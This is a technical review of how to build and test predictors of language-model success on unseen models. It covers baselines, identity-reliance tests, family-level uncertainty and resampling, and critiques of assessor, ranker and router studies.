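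Builders should compute a model's base rate from a fixed set of reference questions. Computing it from all the model's answers except the one being predicted gives an absurd AUROC. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, the rate among the other 99 is 69/99 for every success and 70/99 for every failure. Every failure then ranks above every success, so the AUROC is 0. Bulut points out this effect for repeated attempts at one problem.

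Question difficulty is often the hardest simple baseline to beat. In data from 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, Bulut predicted each result from whether the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. There was usually only one other attempt, but this gave an AUROC of 0.873 without using the text of the problem or the solution. Difficulty also carries over between model families to some extent. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) estimated it from 14 OpenAI, Meta and Google models and used it to choose questions for ranking three models from other families. Choosing questions one at a time using these estimates beat choosing them at random in seven of nine comparisons. But a fixed selection of questions ranked the three models in roughly reverse order on both measures of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

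For questions that the training models have answered, the difficulty baseline can simply use the share that got each one right. For new questions, it has to learn difficulty from the text. Builders can also combine it with the new model's base rate:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-\delta_q)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, estimated from its reference answers, and $\delta_q$ is the question's difficulty. Combining the two ranks the questions in the same order for every model, and only the overall level of predicted success differs between models. An assessor that predicts better than this combination has learned something about how the new model's pattern of successes and failures differs from the common one.

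The fourth baseline should use the same learning method, question descriptions and training cells as the full assessor, so that only the model features differ. The fifth tests whether the pooled data help. Pacchiardi and colleagues ran both. They selected the best version of the reference-only assessor independently of the generic one, which matters because a poorly tuned baseline would make the full assessor look better than it is.

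Which method predicts best can depend on how many of a new model's answers are observed, so a comparison at only one number can mislead. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) predicted new models' accuracy on 112 tasks that none of the observed questions came from. When every model was given the same questions, the paper's method, based on item response theory, beat a separate regression for each task until the number of observed answers reached 1,024, when the regression overtook it. The paper also scored predictors only on questions whose answers they could not observe. In many earlier tests of benchmark prediction, the observed questions counted towards the average being predicted, so any method became perfect once every question in the benchmark was observed.

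The specific assessor is the practical alternative for someone willing to collect the data. A generic assessor can outperform it, since pooling can improve predictions. Even a generic assessor that predicts slightly worse may be the better choice, because it needs far fewer answers.

### Tests for reliance on identity

Baselines show how much an assessor gains from its model features, but not how it uses them. Builders can investigate this by changing the features while keeping the question fixed.

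The simplest change is to hide the features, for example by replacing them with the training average. Another is to give each held-out model the features of another model. If the within-model AUROC stays the same, the features don't help the assessor rank that model's questions, although they may still help it estimate the model's overall success rate. If the AUROC drops, the features carry useful information about the right model.

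Swapping names is most informative for predictors that read the answer. Builders can select questions on which two models chose the same option, so both are right or both are wrong, and show the predictor that option under each name. Any change in the prediction comes from the name. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) uses a careful version of this design to study whether AI agents favour items from certain websites. It pairs two items that meet a request equally well and presents them four times, so that each item appears once with each source in each position. The source appears only in the web address, so everything else stays constant.

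A second test is to check whether a classifier can identify the model from the assessor's inputs. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* describes such a check on recordings of children's movements. When recordings of the same child were in both the training and test data, classifiers identified the child perfectly, so they could have based a diagnosis on recognising the child. This test suits full responses, which vary from question to question. It is useless for a fixed string of reference answers, because the string is the same in every cell of a model's row and nearly always unique to that model. The test also can't show that an assessor uses the model's identity, even when the inputs reveal it.

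Shuffling the outcomes measures how much a predictor can gain from recognition alone. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers for Parkinson's disease that used several recordings from each person. They randomly reassigned the diagnoses between people, gave all of a person's recordings the same label, and retrained the classifier. It could no longer learn anything about the disease, but it could still recognise a person and recall the assigned label. With voice recordings from 22 people, the AUROC after shuffling was centred on 0.95. The AUROC with the real diagnoses was no higher, so the classifier had learned little beyond who was speaking.

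That procedure needs one label per person, whereas a subject model has both successes and failures. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* shuffles outcomes only within each scanning site or gender, which fits this case better. For an assessor, builders would shuffle each model's results among its own questions, separately in the training and test data, and then retrain. This keeps each model's base rate but removes the link between its results and the questions. Any pooled AUROC above 0.5 then comes from base rates, while the within-model AUROC should fall to about 0.5. Shuffling separately within topics such as law and maths would also preserve each model's strengths by topic, and so measure how much those contribute.

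Finally, builders can compare scores on known and held-out models over the same questions, ideally by training the assessor once with the test models' families and once without. *ModelLens* (2026), a system that recommends models for a task, trained one version on all families and another without the modern ones, then tested both on the same held-out set. Three measures of the quality of the top ten recommendations differed by less than five percentage points between the versions. The study also separates test datasets that appeared in training from new ones.

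### How many families a test needs

Eight test models and 1,285 questions give 10,280 test cells, but the cells are not independent. A model's peculiarities affect all of its cells, and related models share some peculiarities. For a claim about new models, the independent units are the test models, or their families if models in a family resemble each other.

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the scores between families and $F$ the number of families. The usual 95% interval for the average is

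$$\text{average} \pm t_{F-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt F}$$

where $t_{F-1}$ is a multiplier from the t distribution, equal to 3.18 for four families and 2.20 for twelve. Users may care more about the range in which the next family's score will probably fall. Van Klaveren and colleagues calculate such a range, which adds the differences between units to the uncertainty about the average. For $s = 0.05$ the results are:

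| Test families | Interval for the average AUROC | Range for one new family |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±0.08 | ±0.24 |
| 8 | ±0.04 | ±0.13 |
| 12 | ±0.03 | ±0.12 |
| 30 | ±0.02 | ±0.10 |

More questions make each family's score more precise but don't reduce the differences between families. Suppose the choice of questions adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to each family's score. An unlimited supply of questions would remove that noise, but it would narrow the interval for four families only from about ±0.09 to ±0.08. In the hospital data, van Klaveren and colleagues estimated an average concordance of 0.77 and a range of 0.60 to 0.95 for a new centre.

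Existing tests of assessors are small by this standard. On HELM-Lite, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested assessors on eight models: four from Anthropic's Claude family and four from Meta's Llama family. They chose two developers absent from the training data to make the test hard, but two families with $s = 0.05$ would give an interval of ±0.45. On their other dataset, all four test models were versions of GPT-4, so we can't tell from it how much scores vary between families.

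Radiologists have studied this kind of sample size in detail, because several of them often read the same scans. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, calculated how many patients a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUROC between two imaging methods. The study needs 170 patients with six readers and 213 with five, but with three readers even 2,000 patients are not enough. Comparing two assessors on the same subject models has the same structure, with models in place of readers and questions in place of patients, though the exact numbers would differ.

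Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general. With fewer, they advise limiting the conclusion to the readers in the study. Ordinary comparisons of language models are similarly limited to the models tested. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats the models as fixed and the questions as a random sample. This suits someone who wants to know which of six particular models is best, but the resulting intervals don't apply to a seventh model.

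### Resampling models and questions

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data with replacement and recomputing the score each time. Drawing individual cells would treat them as independent. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, calculates how far this understates the variance of an average over a table. For a table with 8 rows and 1,285 columns, drawing cells would understate the variance from differences between rows by a factor of more than 1,000. Owen also argues that a method which fails for a simple average can't be trusted for more complicated statistics, and AUROC is one of these.

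Owen's alternative draws rows and columns separately and uses the cells where they cross. Adapted to families and questions, it has four steps:

1. Draw as many test families as the test contains, with replacement, and keep all the models in each.
2. Draw the questions with replacement, and use the same draw for every model.
3. Compute each model's AUROC and average first within families, then across them.
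4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages.

If each draw uses the same questions for every model, an unusually easy or hard draw affects all of them. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) uses shared draws for 20 models and the correlations between all 190 pairs, because separate draws for each pair would destroy the dependence between the pairs. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) instead draws 53 runners, the top-level units in its data, and then draws cases separately within each. This accounts for the dependence within runners but, as the paper acknowledges, not fully for the cases that runners share. When Zhao and colleagues evaluate training-run forecasts, they sample runs that share part of a trajectory as a group.

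Owen, citing earlier work by McCullagh, reports that no bootstrap is exact for crossed data. In large tables, drawing rows and columns separately makes the interval slightly too wide. With few families, the bigger problem is an interval that is too narrow. Resampling four families gives only 35 different samples, and the resulting interval is about half as wide as the t interval. The wild cluster bootstrap instead keeps or reverses the sign of each group's deviations, but *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) notes that its usual form has only $2^G$ possible samples for $G$ groups, or 16 for four families. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) warns that the t interval can also be unreliable when groups are few or very unequal. With four families, listing the four scores is the clearest way to report the result.

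### Leaving out one family at a time

Holding out each family in turn lets a test cover more families without setting them all aside at once. Medical researchers call this internal-external cross-validation. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* recommends it over a single split and requires repeating the same model-building steps in every round. For an assessor, those steps include choosing reference questions and estimating difficulty.

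Repeated random splits take less computation, but more repeats don't add models. Krumdick and colleagues randomly split 65 models into 55 for training and 10 for testing, and did this 20 times. This gave 200 test results, an average of about three per model. The 20 scores aren't independent, so treating them as if they were would make the interval too narrow.

Rotation has a milder version of this problem. With twelve families, any two rounds share ten of their eleven training families, so an interval based on the twelve scores is only approximate. The scores also come from twelve slightly different assessors, while the one that users receive will probably have trained on all the families. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* points out that leaving out each centre in turn doesn't guarantee good predictions in settings that none of the centres represent. Similarly, rotation over today's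 families can't establish how well an assessor will do on a new kind of model.

Tuning on the test models makes all of these scores too optimistic. Suppose 20 versions of an assessor are equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.70, and the test has a standard error of 0.025. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 0.75 on average. Versions tested on the same models tend to have similar errors, which reduces this overestimate but doesn't remove it. Adding questions won't help much, since a version may score best because it happens to suit the few model families in the test.

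Nested rotation keeps tuning separate from scoring. The protocol for *The Safety INdEx of Prehospital On Scene Triage (SINEPOST) study*, which concerns decisions by ambulance crews, describes the general method. An outer loop sets aside one part of the data for scoring, and an inner loop splits the rest to choose the settings. With twelve families, the inner loop holds out each of the eleven remaining families in turn, so every candidate needs 132 training runs. That is practical for logistic regression but takes a lot of compute for a fine-tuned language model, whose builders may prefer a fixed set of validation families. If they have used the test scores to make changes, they need new test models, such as ones released after the last change.

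## Assessors of single answers tested on unseen models

Pacchiardi et al. and Xiao et al. each trained a predictor on many models' results and tested it on models outside the training data. Pacchiardi et al.'s generic assessor came close to assessors trained on the new models themselves, but always did slightly worse on familiar kinds of question. Xiao et al.'s pooled predictor, by contrast, beat the model-specific predictor on one new model and tied with it on another. The generic assessor received only the question, while the pooled predictor also received the new model's answer and could check it.

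### Predicting from reference answers

Pacchiardi and colleagues used two collections of results, HELM-Lite and KindsOfReasoning, which they assembled from 22 existing datasets. They divided the models as follows.

| | HELM-Lite | KindsOfReasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 18 models from nine developers | 8 OpenAI models, from text-ada-001 to GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Validation | Falcon 40B, GPT-4, Luminous Extended, Command Light | text-davinci-003 and a later GPT-3.5 Turbo |
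| Test | 4 Claude and 4 Llama models | 4 versions of GPT-4 |
| Relatives of the test models in training | None from the same developers | Older models from the same developer |

HELM-Lite tests predictions for models from new developers, and KindsOfReasoning tests them for a stronger generation of models from a familiar developer. Bowyer and colleagues found that weaker models' results can be a very misleading guide to a stronger model's average score. The KindsOfReasoning test couldn't reveal that problem because its only measure was AUROC, and an assessor could score well on AUROC even if it gave GPT-4 far too low a chance of success on every question.

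The validation models were easier to predict than the test models. All four validation models on HELM-Lite had a close relative in training, such as Falcon 7B for Falcon 40B, so the selection favoured versions of the assessor that predict well for relatives. The candidates included versions with randomly drawn reference questions, so the selected version necessarily did at least as well as those on the validation data. On the test models, the selected version and the best random one often did about equally well, and each beat the other about as often. The relatives in training could explain this, but so could chance in the selection.

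None of the six systematic methods for choosing reference questions was consistently better than random selection. Each method combined one of two procedures with one of three descriptions of the questions. One procedure grouped similar questions and took the one nearest the centre of each group. The other used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden factors behind many measurements, and took the questions most strongly tied to each factor. The descriptions were embeddings, which training models got each question right, and difficulty estimates from item response theory. With one selection method and one type of classifier, performance on the validation models peaked at around 30 reference questions, so a new model might need fewer than 100 graded answers.

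The assessor also has to combine the reference answers with the description of the question. The simplest way is to put both in one list and fit a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c + \sum_{k} a_k z_k + \sum_{d} b_d f_d(q)$$

Here $z_k$ is the model's result on reference question $k$, and the numbers $f_d(q)$ describe the new question $q$. For a given model, the first sum is the same for every new question, so the reference answers can't improve this assessor's AUROC within any model.

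To rank questions differently for different models, the assessor needs terms that mix the two kinds of input. Pacchiardi and colleagues tried adding products of this form:

$$\sum_k w_k\, z_k\, s(q, r_k)$$

The similarity $s(q, r_k)$ compares the embeddings of the new question and reference question $r_k$. If the weights are positive, a model that got the legal reference questions right receives higher predictions on other legal questions. That rule makes sense for any model, including one the assessor has never seen, although the weights come from the training models' results. Validation selected logistic regression with these products for three of the four ways of splitting the HELM-Lite questions. It selected XGBoost, whose decision trees can combine inputs without being given the products, for the fourth and for all five splits of KindsOfReasoning.

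On familiar kinds of question, the generic assessor almost always matched or beat both an assessor that ignored differences between models and one trained only on the new model's reference answers, so both sources of information helped. But the generic assessor saves less data than the main comparison suggests. On KindsOfReasoning, specific assessors trained on a random 3,000 questions usually did about as well as those trained on all 21,016. A specific assessor therefore realistically needs about 3,000 graded answers from the new model, which is still 30 times the 100 that the generic assessor needs.

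### Where the generic assessor failed

The generic assessor lost to simpler assessors four times, each time on new kinds of question. On KindsOfReasoning, these were causal reasoning and a mixed group that included logical, spatial and analogical reasoning. On HELM-Lite, they were maths and a group of common-sense, medical and academic exam questions. Arithmetic was one of the more predictable splits, but when the reference questions were chosen at random, the assessor's AUROC there fell below 0.4, which is worse than guessing.

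Pacchiardi and colleagues blamed overfitting, and the results for the specific assessors suggest that much of the problem came from the training questions. A specific assessor is trained only on answers from the model it is tested on, so it can't learn other models' quirks. It still predicted poorly on some of the new kinds of question, and sometimes did worse than an assessor trained on only 100 of the same model's answers.

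The validation questions made this harder to avoid, because they came from the same datasets as the training questions. Choosing assessors by validation score therefore favoured those that fit these datasets closely. For the specific assessors, for example, OpenAI's embeddings usually gave the best validation scores, but on new kinds of question they often did worse than the much simpler Word2Vec, which averages lists of numbers, one for each word. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest validating on different kinds of question in future.

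### Rating what a question demands

Pacchiardi and colleagues also suspected that language models might be inherently hard to predict on new kinds of question. Some of the same researchers later worked on *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, whose results suggest that the difficulty came partly from how the questions were described. In the study, GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and how unusual the question is. Ratings run from 0 to 5, and on the knowledge scales the levels correspond roughly to stages of education from elementary school to graduate study. Human raters judged a sample of 900 cases, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

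A random forest, which averages many decision trees, then predicted success from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The study compared this forest with a second one that used averaged word embeddings and with a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B given the question. Each method produced a separate assessor for each of 15 models. The averages below give more weight to stronger models, with calibration errors in brackets.

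| Test questions | Rated demands | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| New tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

The ratings and the fine-tuned model did equally well on familiar tasks, but the ratings did better on new benchmarks. Once the ratings existed, training and testing with them took four seconds per subject model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama.

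Assessors using word embeddings did worse than guessing on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.398 for GPT-4o. The scoring method may have contributed. Leaving out an easy benchmark lowers the average success rate in training, so an assessor that has learned only this average gives easy questions lower predictions than hard ones. If the study pooled the predictions for all held-out benchmarks, this alone would push the AUROC below 0.5. For the same reason, a base rate computed from all of a model's other answers has an AUROC of 0. Builders who hold out each model family in turn can create the same error by pooling the families' results before computing the AUROC.

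These splits hold out questions, tasks or benchmarks but never a model, so every assessor trains on results from the model it predicts. The supplement to *General Scales* describes one pooled version, a "universal assessor" trained on all 15 models with an identifier for each. Its average AUROC was 0.838 on familiar tasks, 0.812 on new tasks and 0.735 on new benchmarks, so pooling made little difference. The supplement suggests that a description of the model might improve the results, but leaves this for later work.

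The supplement also gives some evidence that such an assessor could struggle with a new model family. It lists the ten ratings that mattered most for predicting each family's success. Logical reasoning came second for Meta's Llama models and fifth for OpenAI's, but was not on the list for DeepSeek's models, which are Qwen models distilled from the reasoning model R1. An assessor trained only on Llama models might therefore give logical reasoning too much weight when predicting the distilled models. The evidence is weak because many of the ratings are correlated, and importance scores can shift easily between correlated inputs.

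### Predicting from a model's own abilities

The same supplement tests a predictor that needs no training and uses no other model's results. It first estimates the subject model's ability $a_i$ on each of the 18 scales, defined as roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. It then compares each ability with the question's demand $d_i$:

$$S = \left(\frac{1}{19}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{18}\sigma(a_i-d_i)^r + u^r\right]\right)^{1/r} \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

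Here $u$ measures how easy the answer is to guess, and $r$ controls how much a single weakness counts. For example, take a question with only two demands and no chance of guessing. A model gets 0.88 on that scale for the first demand, where its ability is 4 and the demand is 2, and 0.12 for the second, where its ability is 3 and the demand is 5. A plain average ($r=1$) would predict a 0.50 chance of success. But a model usually fails if it lacks any one of the abilities it needs, so the prediction should be lower. With $r=0.25$, the best of the three values tested, it is 0.37.

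This formula had an average AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.839 for the trained assessors on familiar tasks and 0.826 for GPT-4o. Its calibration error was much higher, at 0.106. The abilities appear to come from the same questions used in the test, but 18 numbers can hold very little information about 16,108 results.

The formula never uses other models' results, so it can't learn shortcuts from them, and it treats new and old models the same way. However, measuring a new model's abilities requires running it on the full set of questions or on a reduced set of 6,179. Even the reduced set is far larger than 100 reference questions, and larger than the roughly 3,000 that were nearly enough for a specific assessor on KindsOfReasoning. An obvious next step would be to give the 18 abilities to a generic assessor as model features and test it on held-out families.

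### A predictor that reads the answer

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on graded responses from eight models: five Qwen models (including Qwen3-8B itself), two Llama models and Gemma3-27B. The resulting predictor receives the responding model's name, the question and the full response, and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the response is correct. Its prediction is the probability it gives to "yes". The responses to MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, averaged 198 tokens and often included reasoning.

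They tested this pooled predictor on two models outside the training data, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B. The test questions were also new, because the same questions were held out for every model. The model-specific predictors had the same design, but each was trained only on data from the model it was tested on.

| | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phi-3-mini** | | | |
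| The model's own confidence | 0.682 | 0.643 | 0.042 |
| Specific predictor | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.026 |
| Pooled predictor | 0.800 | 0.876 | 0.017 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | | | |
| The model's own confidence | 0.870 | 0.861 | 0.074 |
| Specific predictor | 0.873 | 0.876 | 0.022 |
| Pooled predictor | 0.871 | 0.877 | 0.029 |

Phi-3-mini is the harder test of the two because no other Microsoft model was in the training data. The pooled predictor used no graded answers from Phi-3-mini but did better on every measure than a predictor trained on close to 10,000 of them, a result that family resemblance can't explain. For Qwen3-32B, the training data included five Qwen models, one of them a smaller model from the same generation, yet the pooled predictor only tied with the predictor trained on Qwen3-32B's own answers. Xiao and colleagues describe Qwen3-32B as a reasoning model, unlike any in the training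 data, so it may have been less familiar to the pooled predictor than its name suggests.

The pooled predictor's lead over the specific predictors was smaller on the two held-out models than on the eight models in its training data. Its AUROC on MMLU was 0.030 to 0.064 higher than theirs for the eight models, 0.023 higher for Phi-3-mini and 0.001 higher for Qwen3-32B. This suggests that the pooled predictor does worse on unfamiliar models, but the two models may simply differ from the other eight. Training a second pooled predictor with Phi-3-mini included would show how much of the difference comes from holding that model out.

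The specific predictors may also have been too weak a comparison, because each made only one pass through its own model's data, about an eighth of what the pooled predictor trained on. In a check on Llama3.1-8B, Xiao and colleagues let both kinds train until they stopped improving. The specific predictor's AUROC rose from 0.857 to 0.894, and the pooled predictor's from 0.890 to 0.912. A gain of 0.037, like the specific predictor's, would have put the specific predictor for Phi-3-mini ahead of the pooled one in the table. The pooled predictor would probably have gained from longer training too, so it's unclear which would have scored higher.

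### How much comes from checking answers

Much of the pooled predictor's success probably comes from Qwen3-8B's knowledge of the exam material. In a separate experiment by Xiao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B judged five models' answers without any training on graded results, and its AUROC ranged from 0.794 to 0.844. On Llama3.1-8B's answers it scored 0.819, compared with 0.857 for the specific predictor and 0.890 for the pooled one. The experiments are not strictly comparable, since Llama3.1-8B's confidence in its own answers scored 0.717 in one and 0.807 in the other. Even so, a predictor that can tell right answers from wrong ones before training already has much of the ability it needs to assess any new model.

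Removing parts of the input shows the same dependence. These are the AUROCs for Llama3.1-8B, which was in the pooled predictor's training data:

| Input | Specific predictor | Pooled predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Question and answer letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |

The question-only version is the most exposed to model-specific shortcuts because it has no answer to check. Xiao and colleagues don't report testing it on Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B, so their held-out results don't show whether an assessor that predicts success before the model answers would work on a new model.

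### Removing the model's name

To measure what the predictor gains from knowing which model it is judging, Xiao and colleagues retrained the answer-letter version without model names.

| Predictor given the question and answer letter | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, with names | 0.789 | 0.852 | 0.034 |
| Pooled, without names | 0.763 | 0.847 | 0.034 |
| Specific | 0.745 | 0.810 | 0.023 |

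Without model names, accuracy (the share of predictions on the correct side of 0.5) fell by 2.6 percentage points, but the AUROC fell by only 0.005, which could be noise in a test of about 3,500 questions. The name therefore did little to help the predictor rank one model's answers. It also seems not to have supplied the model's base rate, because removing it should then have worsened calibration, and the calibration error stayed the same. The pooled predictor without names still beat the specific one on accuracy and AUROC, so most of the benefit of pooling must have come from patterns shared by several models.

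This test used a known model, so it measures how much the predictor relied on a familiar name. With a held-out model, the predictor could instead use the name to recall the model's reputation. Phi-3's technical report dates from 2024 and Qwen3's from 2025, so Qwen3-8B's pretraining text may well include published results for Phi-3-mini.

### Why the two studies disagree

The table below compares pooled and specific predictors on familiar kinds of question. A positive number means the pooled predictor had the higher AUROC.

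| Study | Reads the answer | Subject models | Pooled minus specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Yes | 8 in training | +0.041 on average |
| Xiao and colleagues | Yes | Phi-3-mini, held out | +0.023 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Yes | Qwen3-32B, held out | +0.001 |
| Xiao and colleagues | No | Llama3.1-8B, in training | +0.046 |
| *General Scales* | No | 15 in training | −0.001 on average |
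| Pacchiardi and colleagues | No | 12 held out | Slightly negative |

Only the last row combines held-out models with predictions from the question alone, and it is the only one where the pooled assessor does worse than the specific assessor. This fits the idea that an unfamiliar model hurts predictions more when the predictor can't check the model's answers. That idea may also explain why Pacchiardi and colleagues needed 100 graded answers from each new model to come close to the specific assessor, while Xiao and colleagues matched or beat it without any graded answers from the new model.

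Other differences could produce the same pattern. A fine-tuned language model can learn more from 80,000 examples than a logistic regression can from embeddings. The rival assessors also differed in strength. Those for KindsOfReasoning had more than twice as many graded answers as the specific predictor for Phi-3-mini, and were chosen from several classifiers. The tie in *General Scales* suggests that how questions are described also matters. An assessor mainly learns from pooling which questions are hard, and the demand ratings may already contain most of that information.

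Running the question-only predictor on Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B would remove most of these differences. This would take little effort because the graded answers for both models already exist.

### New models or new datasets

Xiao and colleagues conclude that their predictor transfers better to new model families than to new datasets. They base this mainly on calibration error, which was 0.017 and 0.029 on the two new models but 0.105 on the TriviaQA dataset.

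The ranking results support the conclusion much less, because the pooled predictor tied with the specific one on TriviaQA, as it did on Qwen3-32B. A pooled predictor trained on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.905, so training on MMLU instead lowered the AUROC by only about 0.01.

The change of dataset was also larger than the change of models. Moving from MMLU to TriviaQA changes the subject matter and replaces multiple choice with free answers, while the new models were tested on the same benchmark in the same format as the training models. A model far weaker or stronger than the training models might have worsened calibration as much as the move to TriviaQA did. Two held-out models, one of them from a family in the training data, are too few to estimate how often that would happen.

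The other two studies make the conclusion more plausible. In *General Scales*, the fine-tuned Llama assessors' scores fell from 0.840 to 0.692 when the benchmarks changed and the subject models stayed the same. In the reference-question study, the generic assessor performed close to the specific ones when only the models were new, but even assessors trained on the test model did worse on new kinds of question. So far, new kinds of question have reduced assessors' performance more than new models have, at least for the models tested, the latest of which came out in 2025.

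The HELM-Lite data would allow a more direct comparison. In the split that holds out legal questions, the generic assessor trains on neither those questions nor any Claude or Llama model. Its AUROC on legal questions for the 18 training models would show the effect of new questions alone. To show the effect of new models alone, some of the other questions could be set aside before training and used to measure the assessor's AUROC for the Claude and Llama models.

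## Model rankers and routers tested on unseen models

A model ranker orders the available models for a dataset, and a router picks a model for each question. Both depend on predicted success. A ranker needs to know which models will do best on average over a dataset, while a router typically chooses the model with the best balance of predicted success and cost:

$$\hat m(q) = \arg\max_m \big[\hat p(m,q) - \lambda\, c(m,q)\big]$$

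Here $\hat p(m,q)$ is the predicted probability that model $m$ answers question $q$ correctly, $c(m,q)$ is the cost of the answer, and $\lambda$ sets how much the user cares about cost.

A router can make this choice largely from base rates. Suppose it predicts success using only $\theta_m - \delta_q$, where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $\delta_q$ is the question's difficulty. The model with the highest ability then has the highest predicted success on every question. If cost doesn't matter ($\lambda = 0$), the router sends every question to that model and matches its accuracy. A router's accuracy is evidence that it uses information about individual questions only if it beats the best single model or a simple mix of models that costs the same.

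### A ranker without thirteen model families

The ranker *ModelLens*, released in May 2026, learned from 1.62 million published results for 47,000 models and 9,600 datasets. Most results come from Hugging Face, where developers post scores alongside their models. The scores vary in metric and test conditions, so the ranker learns only how models compare within each combination of dataset and metric. It adds a general score, based on a model's size and family, to an adjustment for the dataset. Training with ID dropout also lets it score models that were not in its training data.

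Its builders measured the rankings mainly with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of models:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The ranking score is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one, and it is weighted so that mistakes near the top count more. The ranker scored 0.868 when filling gaps in a partly known table, 0.745 on new datasets, and 0.402 on 375 models released after the training models. New models therefore seem to be harder for this ranker than new datasets, whereas assessors of single answers did worse on new kinds of question than on new models. However, the three tests rank different sets of models, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

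The test on later models follows the release-date rule, so the training data can include relatives of the test models. The family test is stricter, because the builders removed every result from 13 modern families, including Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek, from the training data. They moved these 364,517 results, or 22% of the total, into a test set with 4,943 models and 19,850 rankings. The table compares the ranker trained on the remaining results with the standard one.

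| Measure | Trained without the 13 families | Trained on all families |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG@10 | 0.723 | 0.761 |
| NDCG@30 | 0.748 | 0.849 |
| A top model appears in the first 10 | 0.775 | 0.767 |
| A top model appears in the first 50 | 0.668 | 0.848 |
| Weighted τ | −0.075 | 0.157 |

NDCG@10, or normalised discounted cumulative gain, measures the quality of the first ten recommendations. In its simplest form, each recommended model has a value $g_i$, and the value counts for less further down the list:

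$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

NDCG divides a ranking's DCG by the DCG of the best possible ranking, so it is at most 1. It can be high even for a bad ranking. For example, if three models have values 3, 2 and 1, listing them in exactly the wrong order gives a DCG of 1 + 1.26 + 1.5 = 3.76, compared with 4.76 for the right order. The NDCG is therefore 0.79, even though Kendall's τ is −1.

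The builders interpret the small fall in NDCG@10 as "evidence against family-level memorization", arguing that a ranker that relied on memorised results for each family would have collapsed without them. But its weighted τ did collapse. An unweighted τ of −0.075 would mean that the ranker put 46% of pairs in the right order, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 58% for a τ of 0.157. In rankings that included at least one DeepSeek model, weighted τ fell from 0.59 to −0.05. It fell from 0.50 to 0.09 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.13 for Llama, and rose only for OLMo.

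The builders reply that finding the right set of strong candidates matters more to users than ordering similar models correctly. That is reasonable, but an NDCG@10 of 0.723 doesn't establish that the ranker found the right set. In their test on later models, ranking by number of downloads gave an NDCG@10 of 0.858 and a weighted τ of −0.296. In their test on new datasets, ranking by size alone gave 0.721 and 0.059. They don't report these simple baselines for the family test, so it's unclear how much of the 0.723 came from learning. NDCG@10 also leaves out rankings with fewer than ten models, and in a ranking of exactly ten, every model makes the top ten regardless of how the ranker orders them.

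The comparison ranker is also a problem. The paper calls it a "ceiling" and describes its training data as the full data including all modern families, so it had apparently trained on many or all of the test results. If so, it should do much better than 0.157. In rankings with Yi models, its weighted τ was only 0.006, and both rankers ordered those models about as well as chance. Leaving out Yi's results could therefore hardly make the rankings worse, yet the paper counts Yi among the families that generalise with almost no loss, because NDCG@10 was the same with and without the family's results. A fairer comparison would use a ranker trained on some of the 13 families' results and tested on others.

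One design choice may have made τ fall more than it had to. The builders kept an identifier for each missing family but never trained it, to see whether size and description could make up for it. Each missing family was therefore represented by arbitrary numbers, which could raise or lower the scores of all its models together. A shared identifier for unknown families might have led to a smaller fall. As run, the test suggests that this ranker depends heavily on family results to rank modern models.

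### Adding new models to a router

Routers encounter new models whenever a provider updates its selection. Three studies from 2026 tested routers on such models, and each gave the router different information about them.

In *R2-ROUTER*, Xue, Lou and colleagues (2026) built a router that chooses a maximum answer length as well as a model, since a strong model with a short limit can cost less than its usual price suggests. To handle new models, they combined it with UniRouter, an earlier router that describes each model by its errors on a set of validation questions. They began with six models and added five. Four of the five came from the same family as one of the original six. For example, they added GLM-4.5-Air when the set already included GLM-4.6. Only Mistral 7B came from a new family.

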